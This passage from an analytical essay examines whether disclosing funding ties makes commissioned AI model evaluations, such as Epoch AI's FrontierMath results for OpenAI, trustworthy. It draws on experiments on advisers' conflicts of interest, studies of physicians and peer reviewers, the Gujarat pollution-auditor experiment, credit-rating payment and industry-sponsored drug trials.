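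OpenAI meets the test for waiver because it knew all the terms from the start. The contributors do not meet it, because they agreed to secrecy without knowing who owned the problems and had already handed over their work by the time they found out. Readers who saw the acknowledgement on 20 December knew little more. The word "support" could mean many things, as one commenter remarked, and the acknowledgement did not mention that OpenAI owned the problems or could see the answers. Readers who accepted the o3 score that day therefore had not agreed to those conditions.

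Epoch promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and access before they took part, and to publish such arrangements proactively. Its later disclosures are much more specific. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* states that OpenAI has all 290 problems in the benchmark's three easier tiers and the solutions to 237 of them. OpenAI also has 28 of the 48 problems in the hardest tier, with their solutions. The post gives separate scores for the problems whose solutions OpenAI has and those whose solutions Epoch holds back.

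If access had helped GPT-5.4 Pro, it should have done better on the first group. In the easier tiers, it solved 52% of the first group and 42% of the second, but in the hardest tier it solved 25% of the first and 55% of the second. Epoch reports that neither difference is statistically significant, but the samples are too small to rule out an advantage. The 10-point gap in the easier tiers has a margin of error of roughly 15 points either way, so the true advantage there could be from zero to nearly 25 points. Still, these results give readers some evidence about the size of any bias, which the hospital cannot get from a statement about the evaluator's income.

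The disclosure also appears outside Epoch's site. Our World in Data, which presents the scores, explains that OpenAI funded the benchmark and that OpenAI's models are among those tested. Epoch's own benchmark page, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, has a standing notice of the funding and of OpenAI's exclusive access to some problems.

Epoch AI's *Funders* page lists two more OpenAI projects in 2026, one of them an audit of FrontierMath's data, along with work for Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic. It also discloses that Epoch invests part of its funds in semiconductor and AI stocks. The page gives amounts for most of Epoch's donations but none for its work with OpenAI, so readers cannot calculate how much Epoch depends on the company.

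Epoch has also changed who owns its tests. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes a collection of unsolved problems, launched in July 2026, that Epoch developed independently and owns outright. Anyone can buy access to the programs that check the answers, though at launch OpenAI was the only buyer. OpenAI therefore still paid Epoch but no longer owned the questions.

### Whether readers can simply ignore a disclosed report

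Defenders of waiver can reply that the hospital needs no right to object because nothing forces it to use the report. The law has to be careful about when a party loses its right to challenge an arbitrator's award because the award binds the loser, whereas an evaluation usually binds nobody. Once the hospital knows about the income, it can disregard the report and decide on other evidence, or buy nothing. On this view, disclosure is enough even though the hospital never chose the evaluator.

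The reply is strong when other evidence is available. After the model's release, the hospital could pay a security firm to try another 100 attacks. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a mathematics benchmark of 68 unsolved problems whose statements and testing code are public. The budget is $300 per problem, so testing one model on all of them costs at most about $20,000. Once the model was available, a reader who distrusted Epoch because of its work for OpenAI could repeat the test without asking either organization. Nobody can do that with the problems OpenAI owns unless OpenAI lets Epoch share them.

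Before a model is released, an outsider cannot repeat even an open test of it without the developer's help. Epoch could include a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra in its first results on the Erdős problems only because it had access. Even an evaluator with access may not be able to show others what it found, because the developer may control the evaluator's notes and records. Charnock and colleagues warn that too much such control could undermine an assessment's independence or credibility.

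Outsiders cannot answer some questions even after a model is released. Apollo Research (2026), which evaluates frontier models, warned in May that without deeper access, governments and outside evaluators may soon struggle to verify safety claims about loss of control, even when a government is buying the system for high-stakes use. Apollo would benefit from deeper access, but the difficulty is real, since customers cannot inspect a developer's internal monitoring by querying the finished model.

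If the hospital ignores the only outside report on such a question, it is left with the claims of the developer, which has an even larger conflict of interest. It may reasonably keep using the report because it has nothing better, and doing so would not mean it had accepted the tie. Switching to a rival model may not help either, if the rival's developer also chose its evaluator and refused access to others. The hospital could do without frontier models altogether, but the patient does not have even that choice. If the hospital relies on the report, the model will handle her records whether or not she would have believed the report.

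Defenders of waiver could rightly answer that this is a problem of access, which disclosure was never meant to solve. But the developer decides who gets access, so it can make the report it commissioned the only one available and then point out that nobody has to rely on it.

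## What disclosure does to the adviser and to the reader

A hospital with only one report may try to correct it for bias. Whether it can do so depends on how the evaluator's tie to the developer has changed the findings.

Suppose the evaluator reports only whether a model passed. Before reading the report, the hospital thinks there is a 70% chance that the model is safe. A safe model passes 95% of the time, whoever tests it. An independent evaluator passes an unsafe model 20% of the time, and an evaluator with a conflict of interest does so 60% of the time.

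Out of 1,000 such models, 700 are safe, and both evaluators pass 665 of them. The independent evaluator also passes 60 of the 300 unsafe models, so about 92% of the models it passes are safe (665 out of 725). The conflicted evaluator passes 180 of the unsafe models, so only about 79% of the models it passes are safe (665 out of 845).

A hospital that doesn't know about the conflict will believe that a model that passed is 92% likely to be safe, when it should believe 79%. Disclosure can correct that mistake, but it can't supply the information that a stricter test would have produced. The independent evaluator would have failed 120 more of the unsafe models, and the hospital still doesn't know which ones they are. If it buys only when it is at least 85% sure that a model is safe, disclosure will stop it from buying any of the 845 models. It avoids 180 unsafe models but also gives up 665 safe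 ones, which it could have bought if an independent evaluator had passed them.

To arrive at 79%, the hospital also has to know that the conflicted evaluator passes 60% of unsafe models, which it can't work out from the disclosed income. If it guesses 30%, it will put the probability that the model is safe at 88%, which is still too high. If it guesses 95%, it will treat the pass as worthless and stay at 70%.

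Readers can correct a constant bias more easily than one that varies. If an evaluator always reported exactly 3 fewer successful attacks than it should, a hospital that knew this could add 3 to a reported 2 and get the true figure of 5. But if the evaluator left out anything from 0 to 6 attacks, adding 3 would be right only on average, and the hospital couldn't tell a model with 2 successful attacks from one with 8.

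Disclosure can also help evaluators that have no conflict. A hospital that thinks half of all evaluators are conflicted, but can't tell which, should be about 85% confident after any pass. If the evaluator convinces the hospital that it has no tie, that confidence should rise to 92%. But the hospital has to believe the evaluator's statement. *The Conflict-of-Interest Discount in the Marketplace of Ideas* (Barrios, Lancieri and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey in which only 2% of economists thought that academic economists disclose their conflicts properly. When readers doubt disclosures, independent researchers are trusted less because other people conceal their conflicts.

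These calculations assume that the evaluator passes the same models whether or not it discloses its tie, and that the hospital corrects sensibly for that tie. Psychologists and economists have tested both assumptions on people giving and receiving advice.

### The coin-jar experiment

*The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) reports the best-known experiment. Daylian Cain's doctoral dissertation, which has the same main title, describes it in detail. The participants were 147 undergraduates at Carnegie Mellon University. Some were estimators, who guessed the value of the coins in each of six jars, and the others were advisers, who suggested values to them. Advisers could examine each jar closely and knew that it held between $10 and $30. Estimators read the suggestion and then saw the jar for about ten seconds from three feet away.

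An estimator could earn $5 for a guess within 50 cents of the true value, less for a larger error, and nothing for an error of more than $5. In one group the adviser's pay followed the same scale, so both wanted an accurate guess. In the other two groups the adviser earned more the further the estimator guessed above the true value, up to $5.50. Estimators in only one of these two groups learned about the conflict, from a note in large bold type under the adviser's suggestion.

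The averages below are from Cain, in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*. The true values of the six jars averaged $18.16.

| | Shared incentive | Conflict, not disclosed | Conflict, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
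| Estimator's earnings per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
| Adviser's earnings per round | $1.69 | $1.50 | $1.86 |

Disclosure raised the advisers' suggestions by $4, although their private estimates were about the same with or without it. Estimators discounted the suggestions by about $2.50 more, but this was less than the increase in the suggestions and could have been due to chance. Their errors grew by more than chance would easily explain. They also earned less and the advisers earned more, though both differences narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

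The estimators' average guess after disclosure was $18.14, which was almost exactly right. Nearly everyone undervalued the coins, so exaggerated advice moved the average closer to the true value, even though individual guesses became less accurate. The experiment is therefore a poor test of whether people discount advice enough. As Cain acknowledged, an estimator who sensibly marked down an inflated suggestion could end up further from the right answer.

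Cain and his colleagues therefore ran a second experiment, with 261 people estimating the sale prices of four houses. Estimators now had detailed information about each house, and each kept the same adviser for all four rounds. The houses had sold for about $190,000 on average. Advisers who shared the estimators' incentive suggested about $204,000, whether or not they disclosed it. Advisers with a conflict suggested about $236,000 when they did not disclose it and $255,000 when they had to write out a disclosure by hand.

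So the effect on advisers also appeared outside the coin-jar experiment. The harm to the people they advised is less certain. The house-price experiment and a later repetition of it each gave little evidence that disclosure made estimates less accurate, although their combined results showed that estimators earned less with disclosure.

### Why a warning can make advice worse

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore proposed two reasons why advisers might exaggerate more after a disclosure. One is moral licence. Most advisers feel some duty to the person they advise, which restrains them, and they may feel less of it once that person has been warned. The other is strategic exaggeration, in which an adviser expects the listener to discount the advice and inflates it to compensate. The same researchers examined both mechanisms in later experiments, reported in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011).

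The mechanisms call for different remedies. A stronger sense of duty to readers might counter moral licence, but it would do less to prevent strategic exaggeration, because an adviser might sincerely believe that a sceptical reader would reach the right answer only if the number were inflated.

They attribute the effect on readers to anchoring, the tendency of a number people have just seen to pull their own estimates towards it, even when they know it is irrelevant. Cain describes an experiment, not yet written up at the time, in which he and Moore asked 112 students several questions, including the population of the United States. They first suggested either 422 million or 141 million, when the true figure was 281 million. Some students read that the suggestion came from somebody trying to make them answer too high, and some that the person was trying to make them answer too low. Others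 read that it was random, or got a vague warning like those in brokers' legal notices. The suggested numbers strongly influenced the answers, and the warnings made no significant difference.

This result is discouraging for the hospital, because some of the students had learned the direction of the bias, which is more than a conflict statement usually reveals. But beyond that, the students had only their general knowledge, whereas a hospital's security staff could look at which attacks the evaluator tried and consider whether it tried enough.

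Disclosure may even make readers more trusting. Cain suggests that a patient whose doctor mentions research funding from a drug's manufacturer might conclude that the doctor is honest, or deeply involved in the subject and so well informed. Sunita Sah, a researcher on conflicts of interest, and two colleagues tested a similar effect by showing about 450 men a video of an actor playing a surgeon who explained the options for treating prostate cancer. When he admitted that as a surgeon he was biased towards surgery, 74% chose surgery, compared with 65% when he did not. The men who heard the admission also rated his expertise more highly. If an AI evaluator discloses that it has worked with a developer for years, readers could easily take that as a credential too.

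### Pressure to follow the advice

After a disclosure, people sometimes feel pressure to follow the advice and do so more often, even though they trust it less. *The Disclosure Penalty and the Altruistic Signal* (Sah and Feiler, 2020) lists this pressure among the unintended consequences of disclosure.

Sah, Loewenstein and Cain showed on a ferry from Long Island to Connecticut that disclosing a conflict of interest can make people more likely to follow biased advice. A man offered passengers $5 for completing a short survey, then let them exchange the money for a lottery that was worth less on average. The lottery was chosen by 8% of passengers when he made no recommendation, 20% when he recommended it, and 42% when he also said he would get a bonus if they took it. Passengers trusted him less after hearing about the bonus, but they didn't want to suggest that he was biased or cost him the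 money.

The pressure depends on the adviser's presence. In another of their experiments, 88% of people followed bad advice from an adviser who had disclosed a conflict, but only 50% stuck with it when they could change their minds after the adviser had left. A hospital that reads a report in its own offices can disregard it without offending anybody, so the pressure probably matters little there. It might matter more for an official who has to tell a respected evaluator, perhaps a former colleague, that a disclosed tie makes the report hard to use.

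### Punishment, reputation and professional norms

In other experiments, disclosure improved advice. Church and Kuang (2009), in *Conflicts of Interest, Disclosure, and (Costly) Sanctions*, gave the person receiving the advice a way to punish the adviser for it. They divided 202 students into adviser-investor pairs. The investor could put up to 100 points into a risky asset and had to predict a hidden value, which was 32. The investment doubled if the prediction was within 10 of that value and halved otherwise. The adviser knew that the value lay between 26 and 50, which made 38 the unbiased suggestion, but earned more the higher the investor's prediction was.

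In some sessions, the investor could decide in advance to have the adviser fined 25 points for advice that turned out to be more than 10 from the true value. An investor who chose this lost 10 points if the investment lost money. Church and Kuang measured bias as the distance between the adviser's suggestion and 38. Without disclosure, bias averaged 20 whether or not the adviser could be fined. Disclosure alone reduced it to 15, a fall that could be due to chance. Disclosure combined with the threat of a fine reduced it to 10, and the investors' predictions became more accurate.

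Only 15% of the investors in that last group chose the fine, so the possibility of punishment seems to have been enough to improve the advice. Predictions improved because the advice was better, while the investors were no better at correcting for bias. When they knew about the conflict but had no means of punishing it, they moved an average of 6 points away from advice that was off by 15. Church and Kuang called the adjustment "woefully inadequate" in every group.

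Experience and reputation may also restrain advisers. Koch and Schmidt (2010), in *Disclosing conflicts of interest*, reproduced the harmful effect that Cain and his colleagues had found, but showed that it shrank or reversed as participants gained experience and could build reputations. In an earlier version, *Disclosing conflict of interest* (2006), they suggested that the harm might arise only because the subjects were inexperienced, and might be less relevant to auditors, who do the same job for years. But they also found that disclosure interfered with building reputations.

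In the laboratory experiments reported in *Keeping a Clean Reputation* (2021), advisers formed reputations that clients used to choose whom to hire. Without disclosure, advisers showed little self-serving bias. Disclosure introduced bias that clients found difficult to detect. Both sets of experiments suggest that reputation can keep advisers honest, but their results conflict on whether adding disclosure helps.

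Professional norms may explain some of the disagreement. *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms* (Sah, 2019) found that disclosure makes advisers think about what people in their position are supposed to do. Ordinary participants playing financial advisers, a role they associated with self-interest, tended to give more biased advice after disclosing, while those playing doctors tended to give less biased advice. Disclosure typically reduced bias among real financial and medical advisers, whose professional norms usually require them to put clients first.

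Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, objected that the encouraging experiments mostly show disclosure reducing deliberate lies. Koch and Schmidt's advisers knew the true value to within a narrow range, and many of them gave figures outside it. When the true value came out, their clients could often see that they had lied. In Church and Kuang's experiment, an adviser who gave bad advice was always fined if the investor chose to punish them, and the investor didn't have to show why the advice was bad. In some of Sah's experiments, the people playing doctors knew that one option was plainly better for the patient, while those playing financial advisers could make an honest mistake. The difference between the two groups might have come from that room for error rather than from medical norms.

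Cain had a professional stake in the argument because he was defending his own experiments. The article declares no conflicts of interest, but such declarations seldom cover this kind of stake. The objection is still good because it identifies a specific difference between the games. It also allows that disclosure could help, since fewer deliberate lies would be a benefit wherever readers can recognise a lie.

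### What expert readers do with a disclosure

The people receiving advice in these experiments were mostly amateurs. Doctors reading medical research are more like a hospital's technical staff reading an evaluation. In *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures* (2012), Kesselheim, Robertson and colleagues asked 269 specialists in internal medicine to judge summaries of trials of three made-up drugs. The researchers varied how rigorous the trials were and what the summaries disclosed about who had funded them.

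The doctors could tell strong methods from weak ones, but according to NEJM Clinician, they were also less likely to consider industry-funded trials rigorous, to have confidence in the results or to prescribe the drug. Barrios and colleagues report that the doctors were half as willing to prescribe drugs tested in these trials as drugs tested in trials funded by the US National Institutes of Health.

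The doctors may have been wrong to do this. An editorial published with the study criticised their scepticism. A doctor who halves the weight of a large, well-designed trial because a company paid for it may withhold a good drug from patients. The study may also have exaggerated the effect. NEJM's *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012) mentions that the participants knew the researchers were studying funding disclosures, which must have drawn their attention to the funding line.

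Two later randomised trials found much smaller effects. In *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes*, Dutch psychiatrists read a summary of a trial of a fictitious antipsychotic. Disclosing industry funding did not change how reliable or relevant they judged it to be, even though they were wary of the drug industry. *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts*, a trial among general practitioners, found no evidence that adding funding or conflict statements to summaries greatly changed confidence in the conclusions.

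Peer reviewers for scientific journals have more reason to read carefully, since their job is to find weaknesses. In a randomised trial published in the BMJ in 2019, Leslie John of Harvard Business School and her colleagues gave the authors' conflict disclosures to some reviewers but not others. The trade magazine Lab Manager reports that 78% of the reviewers who received the disclosures said they had read and understood them, and most agreed that conflicts were important. Yet the disclosures did not affect which papers they recommended for publication.

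John thought this was probably because nobody tells reviewers how to correct for a conflict. A reviewer who learns that an author owns shares in a drug's maker could reject the paper, ask for more analysis or trust the results a little less, but has no rule for choosing among these options. The hospital has no such rule either when it reads about the evaluator's income.

Patients may be even less able to act on a disclosure. Researchers at the Cleveland Clinic randomly chose patients whose doctors had financial relationships of $20,000 or more with industry, and sent them a letter disclosing this before their appointment. Of about 1,900 patients in the study, those who got the letter trusted their doctors no less than the others did and were no more likely to miss or cancel the appointment. A sick patient who doesn't want to look for another doctor has a strong motive to believe the current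 one. A hospital that has already planned its work around a particular model might have a similar motive to believe a favourable evaluation of it.

When asked directly, people say that conflicts of interest greatly reduce their trust in research. Barrios and colleagues told economists and members of the American public about a paper's findings, then about a conflict of interest, and asked how this changed their trust. On average it fell by 28%. But people might already have suspected a conflict, in which case their trust would have been lower from the start and the 28% would understate the effect. After adjusting for how common conflicts are in two economics journals, the researchers estimated that a conflicted paper is worth 39% less to readers than an otherwise identical one without a conflict.

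The size of the payment made little difference. A $10,000 consulting fee reduced trust by 37%, and a $1 million fee reduced it by 44%. If readers of AI evaluations react the same way, an evaluator that gets 1% of its income from a developer may lose nearly as much credibility as one that gets a third. Barrios and colleagues think the respondents more likely believed that authors unconsciously favour their sponsors than that they sell their results. A small fee might be enough to cause unconscious bias, so the respondents may not have been wrong to react to small fees almost as strongly as to large ones.

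In the survey, control over publication affected trust more than money did. Trust fell by 52% when a company supplied the data for a study and kept the right to review the results, but rose by 12% when the company gave up that right. OpenAI's legal right to block some of METR's conclusions about GPT-5.6 Sol is a similar kind of control, although METR took no fee. Readers like those in the survey would probably mind OpenAI's right to block conclusions more than a payment, which is a good reason to disclose editing rights as prominently as money.

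Specialists were more forgiving of conflicts of interest, especially in their own field. When an antitrust paper came from someone who had been an expert witness in a similar case, economists who study competition between firms reduced their trust less than financial economists did. The reverse was true when a financial consultant wrote about a trading strategy. AI evaluation is a small field, and the people best able to judge an evaluator's methods may be the least inclined to suspect the evaluator of bias.

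Across these studies, the reader's discount ranged from nothing to about half, depending on who was reading and how obvious the conflict was. In the example at the start of this section, the right correction was from 92% to 79%. The experiments don't suggest that readers would reliably come close to that correction.

### How closely evaluators resemble the advisers in the experiments

None of these experiments involved evaluators of AI models. The coin-jar advisers were anonymous students who gave one number without reasons and had nothing to lose afterwards. An evaluator signs its work, usually describes its methods and hopes to keep doing this work for years. Other specialists can also criticise a test that was too easy. These differences should make moral licence weaker among evaluators than it was among the students.

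An evaluator on a fixed fee also has a weaker, less direct incentive to exaggerate strategically than the coin-jar advisers had. The advisers earned more when the estimator guessed higher, so they had an immediate reason to exaggerate to offset the estimator's doubts. The evaluator earns the same whether or not the hospital believes the report, though it may hope that a convincing report will please the developer and bring more work.

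In other respects, evaluators have more freedom to be biased than the students did. Anyone could check a student's estimate by counting the coins in the jar, but many findings about AI models have no single correct answer to check against. METR, for example, reached two estimates for GPT-5.4, depending on which successes it counted. Cain and Banker's objection therefore applies strongly here. Disclosure seems to work best on advisers who could be caught lying, but an evaluator can favour a developer through several defensible choices without lying.

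Koch and Schmidt's participants soon learned whether the advice had been good, but an evaluation's accuracy also becomes clear slowly, if at all. If the hospital's model never leaks a record, it may be secure, or nobody competent may have attacked it. If it does leak, the evaluator can reply that this kind of attack was outside the agreed scope. A reputation for accuracy is therefore hard to build or lose, except on tests that other people can repeat.

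Evaluators care about their reputations, but they have to please both the developers who hire them and the people who rely on their findings. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, the people who received the advice also chose the adviser, so honesty brought in business. Developers choose commissioned evaluators, so an evaluator known for finding embarrassing problems may get less work even if it is popular with hospitals. Developers also need evaluators whom the public believes, so a successful evaluator can't look too lenient. But it only has to look strict, because outsiders can seldom check whether it is.

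Sah's results on professional norms raise a similar difficulty. "Clients first" is a good rule for a doctor because the client is the patient, but an evaluator's client, in the ordinary sense, is the developer. A disclosure that reminds evaluators of their professional duties will help the hospital only if they believe they owe those duties to the people who rely on the report. AEF-1 and similar standards could encourage that belief, though nobody has yet tested whether they do.

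Disclosure may do more good before an evaluation starts. Sah and Loewenstein found that advisers who know they will have to disclose a conflict sometimes avoid it, so that they can report having none. An evaluator might turn down a fee for this reason, but could hardly turn down access to the model. Cain warns that advisers may instead go to some trouble to avoid the technical conditions that trigger a disclosure. For example, if evaluators had to disclose fees but not free tokens, a developer could give them tokens instead of a fee.

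Researchers have tested the alternatives to disclosure much less often and know much less about them. In a 2025 review of research on conflict-of-interest policies, S. Scott Graham and his co-authors found that it focused mostly on requiring authors to disclose conflicts. They called for studies of other measures and of the structural conditions that create conflicts.

Better disclosure could at least include the number the hospital needs, which is the share of flawed models that the evaluator passes. The tests with planted flaws that Kalkar and colleagues propose could supply it, if somebody published the results. If the evaluator passed 6 out of 10 flawed models, the best guess would be the 60% in the example, but with so few models the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 26% to 88%. After a pass, the hospital's confidence that a model is safe should then be between 72% and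 89%. If the evaluator passed 60 out of 100, that confidence should be between 76% and 82%.

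## Whether changing who selects and pays changes the findings

If a fund, rather than the developer, chose and paid evaluators, the reports might become more accurate, or the same people might keep writing the same things. The best evidence comes from other industries, and the most direct comes from an experiment on pollution auditors in Gujarat, India. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the state's environmental regulator to change how factories got their auditors. They then had someone else measure the pollution again to check how accurate the auditors' reports were.

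### How plants bought their audits

Since 1996, Gujarat has required plants with a high potential to pollute to submit an annual environmental audit. Each plant in the study normally hired and paid a private audit firm. The auditors visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the wastewater and the boiler's exhaust, and sent their report to both the plant and the regulator.

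As safeguards, the scheme required audit teams to have technical qualifications, renew their certification every two years, and audit no more than 15 plants a year. The regulator could decertify an auditor for filing an inaccurate report. A plant that filed no audit risked closure and the loss of its water and electricity.

But the audits were suspiciously cheap. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average (roughly $480), while a proper audit of a textile plant, by far the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000. Duflo and colleagues concluded that auditors often skipped some of the measurements and presumably based their figures on something else.

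Regulators, auditors and plants all told the researchers that the audits were unreliable, and the regulator reviewed them mostly as a formality. The regulator would have learned nothing from a conflict-of-interest statement, because the scheme itself made each plant hire its own auditor. The regulator knew about the conflict and so didn't believe false reports, but it still didn't know which plants were polluting.

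### Assigning the auditors and checking their readings

The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities. The researchers randomly chose 233 of them for a new system in 2009 and 2010 and left 240 under the old one. Under the new system, they assigned each plant an auditor at random and paid the auditor from a central fund raised for the study. They set the fee in advance at 45,000 rupees, enough to cover a proper audit and leave a small profit.

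Staff from engineering colleges, which could not compete for these audits, then repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings. They arrived unannounced, usually about ten days after the auditor, and measured the same pollutants in the same places. Duflo and colleagues call these repeat readings backchecks. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on how well their readings matched the backchecks. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so the average fee stayed the same.

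Near the end of the second year, the colleges also took readings at some plants under the old system, without warning the auditors that they might. Auditors hired by the plants reported that 93% of plants were within the legal limit for suspended particles, an air pollutant, but 59% of the colleges' readings were above it. The auditors had put 73% of their readings between three quarters of the limit and the limit itself, where only 19% of the colleges' readings fell. A reading in that range made a plant look compliant without making it look suspiciously clean.

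The table gives approximate figures for all the pollutants together, calculated from the researchers' estimates.

| | Plant chose and paid | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings within the limit | 85% | 67% |
| Backcheck readings within the limit | 56% | 62% |
| Gap | 29 points | 5 points |

The new system therefore removed about 80% of the false reports of compliance. Some false reporting continued. Auditors under the new system still reported 39% of their particle readings as just below the limit, while 14% of the backcheck readings fell in that range.

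The same audit firms reported differently under the two systems, so the result can't be explained by better auditors volunteering for the new one. Of the 34 firms working in the second year, 15 had plants under both systems at once. When Duflo and colleagues compared each firm with itself over the two years, it was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit at a plant the researchers had assigned to it than at one that had hired it. A similar comparison on the much smaller set of readings with backchecks found a difference in the same direction, but it could have been due to chance. So most of these firms could apparently measure pollution well enough, and whether they reported it depended on who had hired them and whether anyone was checking.

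Plants under the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system account for part of this difference, which shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations if their readings are capped. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, from J-PAL, the authors' own research network, reports a 28% fall in air and water pollutants, although the original paper found a clear reduction only in water pollution.

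The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed, because the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts in pollution. An accurate report put those plants at the greatest risk of punishment. When the regulator's own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, the regulator threatened closure or cut off the plant's power in over 70% of cases. It did so in under 10% of cases where the reading was less than one and a half times the limit.

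### Which part of the package worked

The experiment changed who chose the auditor, who paid, how much the auditor was paid and whether anyone checked the work, all at the same plants, so it can't show what central payment would have done alone. Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test each measure separately, and they doubted that some would work alone. If fees rose without checks, auditors could keep the extra money or pass it back to the plant. If a central pool paid but plants still picked their auditors, plants could keep looking for lenient ones, as they could if backchecks were the only change. Random assignment at the old price would still have paid auditors too little to take all the measurements.

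Some evidence helps separate the effects of the new system's parts. When the accuracy bonus began in the second year, the pollution that auditors reported under the new system rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the old one. These auditors all became eligible for the bonus at the same time, so another change at the start of that year might have caused the rise. But they had already reported higher readings in the first year, before the bonus existed, so the bonus can't fully explain the difference between the two systems.

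Duflo and colleagues also report evidence, which they treat as tentative, that backchecks made auditors more accurate. Late in the experiment, auditors who had just had a plant backchecked became more accurate at plants that still chose and paid them under the old system. If the evidence is right, repeating some of an evaluator's work could help even where the developer still selects and pays the evaluator.

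For AI evaluation, the experiment supports the fuller pooled-fund proposals, which include repeat evaluations, much more strongly than it supports a law that only sends the developer's fee through a third party.

### Who pays for a credit rating

Credit ratings come closer to a test of payment, because an agency changed who paid it without anyone starting to check its work. Standard & Poor's (S&P) charged investors for its bond ratings until 1974, when it began charging the companies that issued the bonds. Moody's had made the same change in 1970, according to Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012). *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, their paper, compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds before and after S&P switched.

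While S&P charged investors and Moody's charged issuers, S&P gave the same bonds lower ratings than Moody's did. After S&P began charging issuers too, in 1974, its ratings rose until the two agencies no longer differed. If companies had simply become safer borrowers that year, Moody's ratings of those bonds should have risen as well.

S&P raised its ratings only where the conflict of interest was greater, on bonds that promised higher fees or came from weaker borrowers. If it had become more generous for some unrelated reason, its ratings of other bonds would probably have risen too. Duflo and colleagues describe a similar pattern in a later comparison by Strobl and Xia, where an issuer-paid agency and an investor-paid agency differed more in their ratings of the same companies when the issuer-paid agency had more business at stake.

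When S&P switched from charging investors to charging issuers, issuers also gained some say in who rated them. The comparison with Moody's shows that S&P's ratings rose, but not whether the earlier or later ratings were right. S&P may have been too harsh while investors were paying.

Investors who own a bond want it to have a high rating, while those betting against the company want a low one. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) describes research in which participants who rated companies for investors were swayed by the paying client's position. The bias was smaller when the company's investors were more sophisticated. Making customers pay for AI evaluations could cause a similar problem, because an evaluator that wanted repeat business would have a reason to approve models those customers had already bought.

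The Progressive Policy Institute, an American think tank, defends having issuers pay for their own credit ratings. It argues that this produces a stronger and less biased signal than the alternatives, and that higher-rated securities defaulted less often even in the mortgage markets that collapsed in 2008. That record is good evidence that the ratings were not worthless. But an agency can rank every security correctly and still grade them all too generously, which would hurt an investor who buys whatever gets the top grade. AI evaluations have the same weakness when readers check only whether a system passed.

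### Drug trials with declared sponsors

Medicine offers far more data. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, which Lundh and colleagues updated in 2017, combines 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. According to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, those papers cover more than 8,000 trials, and most trial reports declare their funding.

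Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as independent ones to find that the sponsor's product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). If 50 of every 100 independent studies favoured a product, about 64 of every 100 sponsored ones would. Sponsored studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). Cochrane rates the quality of the evidence as moderate for the results and low for the conclusions. The evidence was too weak to show whether sponsored studies reported fewer harms.

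Lundh and colleagues found no difference between sponsored and other studies on most of the standard checks of method, such as how researchers assigned patients to treatments. Sponsored studies did better on blinding, or keeping patients or researchers from knowing who got which treatment. So a sponsored trial can pass the usual quality checks and still favour the sponsor. *Recommendations for a uniform assessment of publication bias related to funding source* lists ways this can happen, including the choice of the rival treatment, the dose, how researchers classify medical events and which analyses they report. An AI evaluator makes similar choices when it picks a baseline or decides which of a model's successes to count.

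The main rival explanation is that companies pay for trials of drugs they already expect to do well. *Pitfalls and Safeguards in Industry-Funded Research* attributes this suggestion to a 2003 review by Lexchin and colleagues, who also listed poor research, unequal doses and the failure to publish some sponsored trials. Companies that are good at spotting promising drugs would get better results from the trials they sponsor, even if everyone involved were honest.

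This could explain much of the difference in results, but it explains another of Lundh's findings less well. In sponsored studies, the conclusions agreed with the results less often than in other studies (a ratio of 0.83, with an interval of 0.70 to 0.98). A better drug should produce better results and conclusions that match them. Only six papers measured this agreement, however, so it gives some reason to doubt that product choice explains everything but supports little beyond that.

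Declaring the sponsor did not eliminate the difference, but the review can't show whether declarations reduced it. That would require comparing sponsored trials that declared their funding with similar ones that hid it. Some of the sponsored drugs may really be better, so the average difference is a poor guide to correcting any one sponsored trial. The ratios also don't apply directly to commissioned AI evaluations, because companies carried out some of the sponsored studies themselves, which is more like a developer testing its own model.

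### Structural rules that disappoint

Some structural rules leave the most important choice, who does the audit, to the client. Gujarat already required rotation before the experiment, limiting an audit firm to three consecutive years at the same plant. Auditors still filed false reports, probably because the plant chose each new firm. An auditor about to lose one client also wants to attract others, so it still benefits from a reputation for leniency.

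When Congress was writing the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, three former SEC chairmen testified in favour of making listed companies rotate their auditors, but Congress left this out. Duflo and colleagues say one drawback of rotation is that a financial auditor has to spend time learning a new client's books. Where this takes a lot of work, they suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year.

Changing teams for every evaluation could take up considerable time when AI evaluators work inside a developer. Suppose a team needs three weeks to learn the developer's systems and another three to test them. A new team each time would spend half its working time learning. A team that did four evaluations would spend 3 of 15 weeks learning, or a fifth, but it would also have longer to grow used to the company's view of its own risks. A fund could reasonably keep a team for several evaluations, provided the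 developer had no part in choosing the next team.

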